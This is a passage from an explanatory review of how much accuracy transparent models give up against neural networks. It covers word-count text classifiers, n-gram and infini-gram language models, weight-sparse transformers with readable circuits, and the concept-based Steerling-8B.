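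Other researchers have asked language models to write a whole network's weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a model called Astra did this for MNIST without seeing any images or using any tools. It designed detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops, then combined them to recognise digits. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, well below the 82.0% from comparing each image with the average image of each digit. Accuracy fell to 12% on rotated digits, so the detectors depended heavily on where the ink was.

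*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) repeated the idea on CIFAR-10 with Claude Opus 5.5. Its networks scored 21% to 28% on raw pixels, below a trained linear classifier. These results show how hard it is to write an image classifier without looking at any data, but they don't rule out a better one that learns from examples.

The same paper then replaced the pixels with the output of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and the language model wrote a table that turned this output into labels. Accuracy rose to 96.1%. Ordinary training on the same output did about as well with only 100 labelled images, so the paper credits the accuracy to DINOv2, the only part of the system that is not transparent.

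## How far do word-count models fall behind neural networks on text?

A single word can reveal a lot about a document, unlike a single pixel in a photograph. An article that mentions a goalkeeper is probably about sport, wherever the word appears. Transparent text classifiers can therefore use inputs that are already meaningful. How much accuracy they lose compared with neural networks depends largely on whether the words alone are enough to determine the answer or their order also matters.

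### Adding up word weights

The reviews "It was good, not bad" and "It was bad, not good" have opposite meanings but contain the same words. A bag of words counts each word and ignores the order, so it represents both reviews identically. A linear classifier then adds up a weight for each word. If "good" has a weight of 1.2, "bad" −1.5, "not" −0.4 and the other words zero, both reviews total −0.7, which logistic regression converts to a 33% chance that the review is positive.

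An n-gram model also counts runs of n consecutive words. If "not bad" adds 1.6 and "not good" subtracts 1.8, the totals become 0.9 and −2.5, or chances of 71% and 8%. Pairs don't help with "not a particularly good film", where "not" and "good" are three places apart. Longer runs would help, but there are far more of them, and most are too rare for the classifier to learn a reliable weight.

Most of the models below use TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count in a document by

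$$\ln\frac{\text{number of documents}}{\text{number of documents containing the word}}$$

In a collection of 10,000 documents, the count of a word that appears in 100 of them is multiplied by 4.6, and the count of a word that appears in all of them is multiplied by zero.

### Topic and sentiment before transformers

Wang and Manning (2012) found in *Baselines and bigrams* that adding word pairs consistently improved sentiment classification. Their best all-round method first scores each word by how much more common it is in one class than in the other. A word that makes up 0.3% of positive reviews and 0.1% of negative ones gets a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. A linear support vector machine (SVM) then learns weights for these scores.

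The notebook *Some Baselines for Sentiment Analysis* reports that a word-count model classified full-length film reviews with 88.3% accuracy using single words and 91.2% when word pairs were added. On three tasks of telling two newsgroups apart, adding pairs lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Word order seems to matter more for classifying opinions than for classifying topics.

Early neural networks didn't always beat word-count models. In 2015 Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun found that n-grams with TF-IDF were still strong competitors on datasets of up to several hundred thousand documents, while their convolutional networks did better on datasets of millions. A year later, researchers at Facebook introduced fastText and reported that it was often as accurate as the deep networks of the time.

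fastText isn't fully transparent. It learns a list of numbers for each word, averages the lists and applies a linear classifier to the average. The numbers have no names. Since every step before the final probabilities is linear, someone could multiply them out to get one weight per word and class, but fastText saves memory by letting unrelated word pairs share the same list, so some of those weights would be hard to interpret.

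In *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*, Galke and Scherp (2021) found that a neural network with one wide hidden layer over word counts beat many newer networks that represent a collection of documents as a graph. The word-count network is a black box despite its simple inputs, because each hidden unit combines the counts of every word in the vocabulary.

### The gap to pretrained transformers

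BERT is a transformer, a neural network based on attention. Google pretrained it to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of their own task.

Scherp, Diera and colleagues have updated their 2022 survey, *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, to cover methods published up to May 2026. The table gives accuracies from the survey. The linear column shows the best of a logistic regression and two SVMs. DeBERTa is a later refinement of BERT.

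| Task | Average words | Linear model | XGBoost on word counts | Wide network on word counts | DeBERTa | DeBERTa's lead over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 8 topics | 119 | 97.5% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 0.8 |
| News, 52 topics | 126 | 94.7% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 2.4 |
| Forum posts, 20 topics | 551 | 83.7% | 73.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% | 3.9 |
| Medical abstracts, 23 diseases | 285 | 69.3% | 58.3% | 66.1% | 75.9% | 6.6 |
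| Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 25 | 77.4% | 64.5% | 76.3% | 90.0% | 12.6 |

The gap is about 18 of 2,189 test articles on the easiest news task, but on film reviews the linear model makes more than twice as many mistakes as DeBERTa.

Fitting a more complex model to the word counts barely improves accuracy. The wide network beats the best linear model only on forum posts, by half a point. XGBoost usually beat linear models on tabular data, but here it does worse than they do on all five tasks, although better tuning might narrow the difference. The lost accuracy therefore seems to come from representing text as word counts, which leaves out word order, rather than from using a linear model.

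But word order can't explain the whole gap on film reviews. A recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, scored 77.3%, no better than the linear model. The best early convolutional network reached 81.5%. Most of DeBERTa's lead probably comes from pretraining. For example, a pretrained model can treat "turgid" like "tedious" even if the labelled reviews never use "turgid".

The sentences are also very short. Wang and Manning's method correctly classified 91.2% of full-length reviews but only 79.4% of single sentences. A long review gives the classifier many more words to add up, so one misleading phrase matters less. The full-length dataset was also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

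The survey found a similar pattern when each document could have several labels. On economics papers with 5,661 possible subject labels, the wide network on word counts had an F1 of 45.4, ahead of BERT (42.1) and just behind the best transformer (45.6). On comments labelled with emotions, the wide network scored 40.1 and the best transformer scored 56.5.

Poor fine-tuning can hide these gaps. Published accuracies for BERT on the film-review sentences range from 76.1% to 86.9%, and a researcher who used the lowest figure would conclude that word-count models were slightly more accurate.

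### Long legal documents

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, compared a linear SVM on single-word counts with seven BERT-type models that Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues had tested on legal texts in 2022. The scores are F1, pooled over all labels:

| Task | Linear SVM | Best of seven transformers |
|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court opinions, by subject | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| European Union laws, by subject | 74.7 | 72.1 |
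| Contract clauses, by type | 86.2 | 88.3 |
| Unfair clauses in terms of service | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Human rights cases, by article violated | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| Human rights cases, by article alleged | 76.1 | 80.4 |

The SVM had an advantage on most of these tasks because Lin and colleagues tuned a separate cut-off for each label, which Chalkidis's team hadn't done for the transformers. Without that tuning, the SVM ties with the transformers on European Union laws and falls further behind them on the human rights cases. It still beats them on Supreme Court opinions, with a score of 78.1.

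Lin and colleagues suggest that word counts do well here because the documents are fairly long and contain enough informative words. Length can't be the only reason, since the human rights cases are long too. Perhaps it is easier to recognise the subject of a case from its vocabulary than to recognise which right was violated.

BERT also had trouble with long documents because by default it uses only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). To get around this limit on the three sets of court cases, Chalkidis's team divided each document into 64 segments and combined the results. When Lin and colleagues ran BERT without this step, its score for predicting which articles were violated fell from 71.2 to 61.9, below the SVM's. Current language models can process much longer documents, so the SVM may not beat them on court opinions.

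The SVMs had between 50,000 and 15 million weights, too many for anyone to read in full, but a lawyer could check a single prediction by looking up the weights of the words in the document.

### Recent studies and large language models

In recent comparisons, the gap still varies by task. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of classifying unsafe Polish text, logistic regression on word and character n-grams had an F1 of 0.868, compared with 0.911 for a fine-tuned transformer. On text from a different source, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496, and the transformer's lead was no larger.

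*Analysing Knowledge Construction in Online Learning* (2025) reports a larger gap in classifying online discussion comments. In identifying comments that don't help build knowledge, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.735 and the best transformer had 0.843. This label depends on what a comment contributes to the discussion, which its vocabulary may not show.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports 89.9% accuracy over six tasks for linear classifiers using word and character counts, against 84.2% for a fine-tuned transformer. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because each linear classifier was trained on examples from its own task, while the transformer was trained on one general set that had no examples for one of the tasks.

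Large language models can classify text from a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. In Scherp and colleagues' survey, GPT-3.5 with 16 examples per class scored 89.2% on the film-review sentences, compared with 77.4% for the linear model. But it scored only 91.6% on both news tasks, where the linear models scored 97.5% and 94.7%. The linear models were trained on more than 5,000 labelled articles, which gave them much more information about how the news agency's editors assigned topics. With a more elaborate prompt, and examples chosen by a fine-tuned transformer, GPT-3.5 scored higher than the linear models on both news tasks.

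Fine-tuned large models did not always beat word-count models either. On the medical abstracts, a fine-tuned Llama 3 with eight billion parameters scored 68.0%, slightly below the best SVM. The same study got only 65.7% from BERT, at least five points less than Scherp and colleagues did, so its settings may have been poor. Combining seven fine-tuned Llama 2 models gave 77.4%.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are old by 2026 standards, and newer models would probably do better on these tasks. Scherp and colleagues also warn that the test documents may have been in the models' pretraining data, which makes such scores hard to interpret.

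### Why inference is harder than sentiment

In an inference task, the classifier has to decide whether one text follows from another. Suppose a notice reads either "The shop is open" or "The shop is shut", and the claim is either "Customers can enter" or "Customers cannot enter". These are the right answers:

| | Customers can enter | Customers cannot enter |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is open | Follows | Doesn't follow |
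| The shop is shut | Doesn't follow | Follows |

This is the same crossed pattern as in the invented bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour depended on the day. A linear classifier adds up separate weights for the notice and the claim, so it can't get all four cases right.

A designer could add a feature for each pairing of a word in the notice with a word in the claim, such as "open" with "can". A vocabulary of 20,000 words would produce 400 million of these features, and most would occur too rarely for the model to learn from them. Question answering has the same difficulty, because the right answer depends on the question and the passage together. We should therefore expect larger gaps on these tasks than on sentiment.

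### Perplexity and smoothed counts

Predicting the next word is harder again, because almost any word is possible and the clues may be anywhere in the preceding text. Researchers usually score these models by perplexity. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words. For example, a model that gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4.

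A basic n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous few in its training text. If "sat on the" occurred 50 times and "mat" came next 20 times, the model gives "mat" a probability of 40%. A word that never followed the phrase gets a probability of zero, and if it follows the phrase even once in the test text, the model's perplexity is infinite.

Smoothing fixes this by moving some probability to words that didn't occur. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the strongest of the classic methods, subtracts a small amount from each count. Suppose it subtracts 0.75 and that ten different words followed "sat on the". This frees 7.5 of the 50 counts, or 15% of the probability, which the model distributes using the shorter context "on the". If the shorter context gives "mat" a 10% chance, its new probability is

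$$\frac{20-0.75}{50}+0.15\times 0.10=0.40$$

If a word never followed "sat on the" but has a 2% chance after "on the", it now gets a 0.3% chance instead of zero. A person could check each step with a table of counts, although the table may have more than a billion entries.

### From counts to neural networks on one benchmark

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, released about 0.8 billion words of English text so that researchers could compare models on the same data. These are some of the results since then:

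| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney, runs of up to 5 words | 67.6 |
| Kneser-Ney, runs of up to 8 words | 62.9 |
| Recurrent network with n-gram features, 2013 | 51.3 |
| Combination of the 2013 models | 43.8 |
| GPT-2, a transformer | 42.2 |
| Large recurrent network, 2016 | 30.0 |

Using longer runs of words helped only a little. In *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014), going from five words to eight lowered Kneser-Ney's perplexity by 7% but made an older smoothing method worse. Most eight-word runs in new text never occurred in the training text, so the model has to fall back on shorter ones.

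The recurrent network did much better, with less than half the perplexity of the five-word counting model. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) cites a perplexity of 30.0 for a single model with about a billion parameters.

A longer memory explains only part of this lead. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) limited a recurrent network to a fixed number of words and found that it nearly matched an unrestricted one when it used about 13 words at a time. The network can also use what it learned from similar contexts. To predict the word after "the nurse poured a cup of", it can draw on sentences about doctors and mugs, while a counting model needs to have seen the same words in the same order.

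However, the benchmark can't show the full value of a long memory because its creators shuffled the sentences. The shuffling also put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. HyperAI's *Language Modelling On One Billion Word* lists GPT-2's score, but OpenAI trained the model on web pages, not on the benchmark's training text. Transformers trained on that text later beat the recurrent network.

Counting models were still useful alongside neural networks in 2013. When Chelba and colleagues combined their models, the best mixture put 26% of the weight on counting models and had lower perplexity than any single model.

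### Infini-gram

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested how well counting could predict text with modern amounts of data. It indexed five trillion tokens and removed the limit on how many consecutive tokens the model could match. The model finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the index and predicts the next token from what followed that text in the index.

A table of every run would be impossibly large, so they used a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what comes next. For "to be or not to be", the list is:

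1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All occurrences of a phrase are in one block. "To be" fills places 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. The program only has to find the block's first and last entries, which takes a fraction of a second even with more than a trillion tokens.

Liu and colleagues measured infini-gram's accuracy on human-written text, using an index of 360 billion tokens. They counted a prediction as right if the model gave the true next token a probability above 50%. Infini-gram was right 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a five-token counting model. When infini-gram could match at least 15 preceding tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time.

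It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts. Some of its success may come from quotations and stock passages that occur in many documents. Liu and colleagues removed index documents that overlapped heavily with the test text, but they note that it's hard to decide whether a repeated sentence is contamination or a normal quotation.

Infini-gram has no perplexity of its own, because it gives zero probability to every token that never followed the matched words. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed its predictions with those of neural models:

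$$P=\lambda P_{\text{infini-gram}}+(1-\lambda)P_{\text{neural}}$$

With an index of 1.8 trillion tokens, the mixture lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters from 4.65 to 3.95. It lowered the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter version from 5.43 to 4.42, better than the 70-billion-parameter version alone. These figures are per token, so they can't be compared with the per-word figures in the table above. Counting evidently captures some patterns that large neural models miss. The mixture isn't transparent, though, because a neural network still supplies part of every prediction.

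The mixture lowered perplexity, but in preliminary tests it sometimes made generated text worse, because infini-gram occasionally predicted a completely irrelevant token that made the text digress. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixture isn't ready to replace neural language models.

### Matching similar passages

A counting model ignores anything in the prompt that comes before the words it matched. Transformers partly overcome this with induction heads, which find an earlier place in the prompt where similar words occurred and copy what came next. If a report has already mentioned "Dr Okafor", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Dr".

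*Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024; later version by Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a hand-built induction head to infini-gram. The model searches the prompt for exact matches and for similar passages with different wording. A reader can see which earlier passage led to a prediction.

A small transformer determines which passages count as similar, so this part of the model is a black box, as in KernelICL. Even with the transformer, Kim and colleagues don't claim their model predicts as well as large language models.

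*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that an induction head with two attention layers can combine evidence from exact and partial matches, much as classical smoothing does, and finds that trained models use this ability. So part of what a transformer does resembles smoothed counting, and a person might be able to follow that part.

Current neural language models can follow instructions, write working programs and answer questions about a document that didn't exist when they were trained, and no counting model has come close. Suppose the prompt is a new rental contract followed by "The tenant must give notice of". If "must give notice of" is the longest ending of the prompt that appears in the index, infini-gram predicts whatever usually followed those words in other documents, regardless of what the contract requires. Matching within the prompt could copy "30 days" from an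 earlier clause. But if another clause doubles the period for tenants who have stayed more than five years, and this tenant has, the model would have to work out the answer of 60 days, which may not appear anywhere in the contract.

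## What does sparsity cost a language model?

Counting models are easy to check but can't do most of what people use language models for. Some researchers therefore keep the transformer and change its design or training so that a person can read more of its computation. These models may need more computing power, predict less accurately or contain a large part that nobody can read, and the designs differ mainly in which of these drawbacks they have.

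### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and each connection is a weight in a matrix. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained at OpenAI with most of these weights set to zero. A zero weight transmits nothing, so anyone tracing what a neuron does can ignore it.

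The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whatever their sign, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.02, and the program can keep two, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. It still calculates updates for all six, so a zeroed weight returns if its update is larger in absolute value than one of the kept weights.

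Training starts with full matrices and gradually tightens the limit on nonzero weights, usually reaching the target halfway through. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The model keeps one dense table, which scores each possible next token from the current token alone. This table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode common token pairs.

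### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still perform the task.

The search gives every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number. Training adjusts the switches to reduce the task error plus a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off sends its average value, so it carries no information about the current text. The target is a log loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

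They then did the same to a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code, and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged the sparse model's performance on the corresponding task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 weights. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

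Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. If each open bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, below that of the flat list. The researchers predicted from the circuit that the whole model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

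A correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram. But the researchers explained only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. In many of the other circuits, especially those for harder tasks, single nodes still have several functions. The researchers also accept that holding a node at its average is a weaker test than setting it to any value it normally takes.

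### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues plot this trade-off as a set of curves and don't reduce it to a single penalty.

They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If the dense model cost $10,000 to train, the sparse one would cost between $1 million and $10 million. The comparison that found circuits 16 times smaller used sparse and dense models matched on loss, so it doesn't account for the extra computation.

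Much of the inefficiency of sparse models comes from hardware. Graphics chips multiply matrices in solid blocks, and on Nvidia's H100 the circuits that do this are about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't fill a block, so the program has to either multiply by all the zeros or use the slower circuits. Training also takes extra computation, because the program has to calculate updates for the zeroed weights to find out which should become nonzero again.

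Better software could recover some of this. Many neurons also stop working during training, which wastes computation, though this may be fixable. But Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because connecting arbitrary pairs of points takes up extra space on the chip. They think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

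When the researchers widened their models by adding neurons, while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Widening spreads the weights more thinly. For example, ten million nonzero weights would average 500 per neuron in a model with 20,000 neurons, but 50 in a model with 200,000. Training on more text also improved prediction, but it generally made the circuits bigger.

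Gao and colleagues say that scaling sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable remains a challenge. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, had about a trillion, more than ten thousand times as many as the sparse models. The makers of the most capable models in 2026 mostly don't publish the models' sizes.

### How many of the remaining weights make sense?

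A small circuit for one task doesn't show that the rest of the model is readable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to measure how large those parts are by testing single weights without choosing a task first.

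They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model for a short rule describing those places. A rule might say that the weight matters after a verb of speech such as "shouted". They then switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and calculated

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_{\text{rule}}-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0}$$

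Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss with the weight always off, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ the loss with the weight on only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. To pass, a rule must have a recovery of at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half the text, and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply must recover no more than 0.25.

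About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably on text that wasn't used to write the rules, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Pythia learned from different text, so a fairer comparison is between a sparse and a dense model that Drori built in 2026 with the same architecture and the same collection of simple stories. The pass rate was 9.6% for the sparse model's weights and 1.5% for the dense model's.

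Sparsity clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model have no short rule that passes. A rule also specifies only when a weight matters, so a reader would still have to work out what the weight does there and how it combines with the others. By the definition used here, a weight-sparse transformer is still a black box, although some of its parts are readable.

Drori's sparse model also keeps a dense output stage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that combining sparse and dense parts this way loses less capability than making the whole network sparse, but the dense stage is harder to interpret.

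### Cheaper designs that leave more unread

Earlier designs reduced performance much less because they imposed much less sparsity. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced softmax linear units, which suppress all but the most strongly activated neurons in a layer. Each neuron's input is multiplied by its share of the layer's total, calculated after exponentiating the inputs to exaggerate their differences. Inputs of 5, 2 and 1 become about 4.7, 0.09 and 0.02.

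People who looked at a neuron's strongest responses could quickly suggest a meaning for about 60% of neurons, up from 35% in ordinary models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say the design doesn't reduce language modelling performance. The competition alone made the models worse, but Anthropic's team recovered the loss by rescaling the outputs afterwards. They warned that rescaling can amplify the weak signals again, so information could be hidden in them. The design also doesn't change the attention layers, and a label for a neuron doesn't explain how the next layer uses its output.

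Backpack models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, make the last step of prediction readable. Each word has a fixed set of vectors that tend to capture different senses, and the model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the vectors for the words so far. A reader can see how much each sense of each word contributed. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of a GPT-2-sized transformer with 124 million, so it needed about 37% more parameters. But an ordinary transformer computes the weights in the sum, so a reader can't see why "bank", for example, contributes its financial sense.

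Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. If each expert handles a narrow subject, a reader might be able to ignore most of the model at any moment. In 2025 Xingyi Yang and colleagues reported that MoE-X, a version built for readability, had lower perplexity than GPT-2. GPT-2 was a weak comparison because it was already six years old, and each expert in MoE-X is still a neural network. Gao and colleagues think that combining experts with sparse weights could reduce both the compute needed to train a model and the effort needed to read it, but they haven't tested this.

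### Predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a network convert its internal representation into a list of named concepts and predict only from that list. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strict bottlenecks reduce performance, and that hybrid versions add a channel not tied to named concepts to compensate.

The largest model of this kind with published costs is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built at the company Guide Labs. It has eight billion parameters, and its designers labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into three parts. The score for a possible next token $y$ is

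$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, $\hat u$ is the same for concepts the model found for itself, $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over and $W_y$ is the output vector for the token. Suppose "vaccine" scores 10, with 6 from named concepts such as immunology, 3 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. These contributions add up exactly.

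Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the scores, by size. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so the share a reader could put into words is smaller. They tried removing the part of the scores that doesn't come from concepts, but kept it because the model lost too much capability. A full transformer decides which concepts are active, as in a Backpack. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) similarly objects that designs with one concept stage near the output reveal little about how the evidence builds up in earlier layers.

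The table compares Steerling with other models of about the same size, before instruction training. The average covers seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Average | MMLU | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
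| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling scores about six points below the average of the other six models and almost 16 below the best. After instruction training, it averages 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for five similar models.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that readability "does not come at the cost of capability". The table can't be used to support or refute this, because the other models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling, and Steerling's training text contained little mathematics or code. A fair comparison would need an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without the concepts, and nobody trained one.

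The team trained matched ordinary and concept-based models at smaller sizes, across a thousandfold range of compute, and reports a small, fixed change in the rate at which loss falls, with no growing penalty. In the usual left-to-right models, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. The team attributes the faster improvement to the fixed size of the concept list, which takes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling. This makes the smallest concept models unusually bad, so the improvement looks steep. If that explanation is right, the trend doesn't show that concept models would eventually overtake ordinary ones.

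The experiments are therefore decent evidence against a penalty that grows quickly with scale, but they don't show how large the penalty is at eight billion parameters. The best prediction of Steerling's loss from the small models was off by 0.11, or about 12% in perplexity, so a penalty smaller than that could easily go unnoticed.

### What a small-scale tie can hide

Average loss is a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on several steps of reasoning, and a readable model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 while an ordinary model gives it 0.9. This raises the readable model's average loss by only $\ln 9/1000$, or about 0.002. The two models would look tied, even though the readable one usually fails at the reasoning.

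Small models may also lack the abilities that a transparent design could harm. Before its extra training on code, Steerling solved 0.4% of the problems in one programming benchmark, a score that a concept bottleneck could hardly have lowered. Most of OpenAI's sparse models read no more than 256 tokens at a time, so tests on them can't show whether sparsity harms the ability to follow a long contract. Evidence on codebook features, which build a model's internal state from a learned list of patterns, is also limited, since the 2026 survey found results only for fairly small models and a few tasks.

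Small tests can mislead, as one did in Steerling's training. The designers tested a schedule that hid more and more of the text as training went on, and it gave a one-billion-parameter model a slight advantage. In the full run, the MMLU score peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. The designers blamed the schedule and dropped it.

Steerling used far less training compute than current frontier models. It took about $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations to train, around a quarter of what GPT-3 took in 2020. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, over 100 times Steerling's total.

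### Small models for study

Gao and colleagues want to study their models as biologists study fruit flies, rather than use them to replace frontier systems. If sparse and dense models learn the same basic circuits, researchers could find a circuit in a readable model and then know what to look for in a large one. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of such models up to the capability of GPT-3. OpenAI also hopes to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, which would avoid the inefficiency of running a sparse one.

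A difference in mechanism between sparse and dense models would count against this use, but an accuracy gap doesn't. Sparse and dense models have trouble predicting the same tokens about as consistently as two dense models do. This is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some tokens are hard for any method. Their shared failure on long nested lists is better evidence, since it followed from a particular way of counting brackets.

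The most direct test used "bridges", which translate between the internal states of a sparse model and those of a dense model trained earlier. The researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second change, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, so neither experiment shows whether a frontier model handles these tasks the same way.
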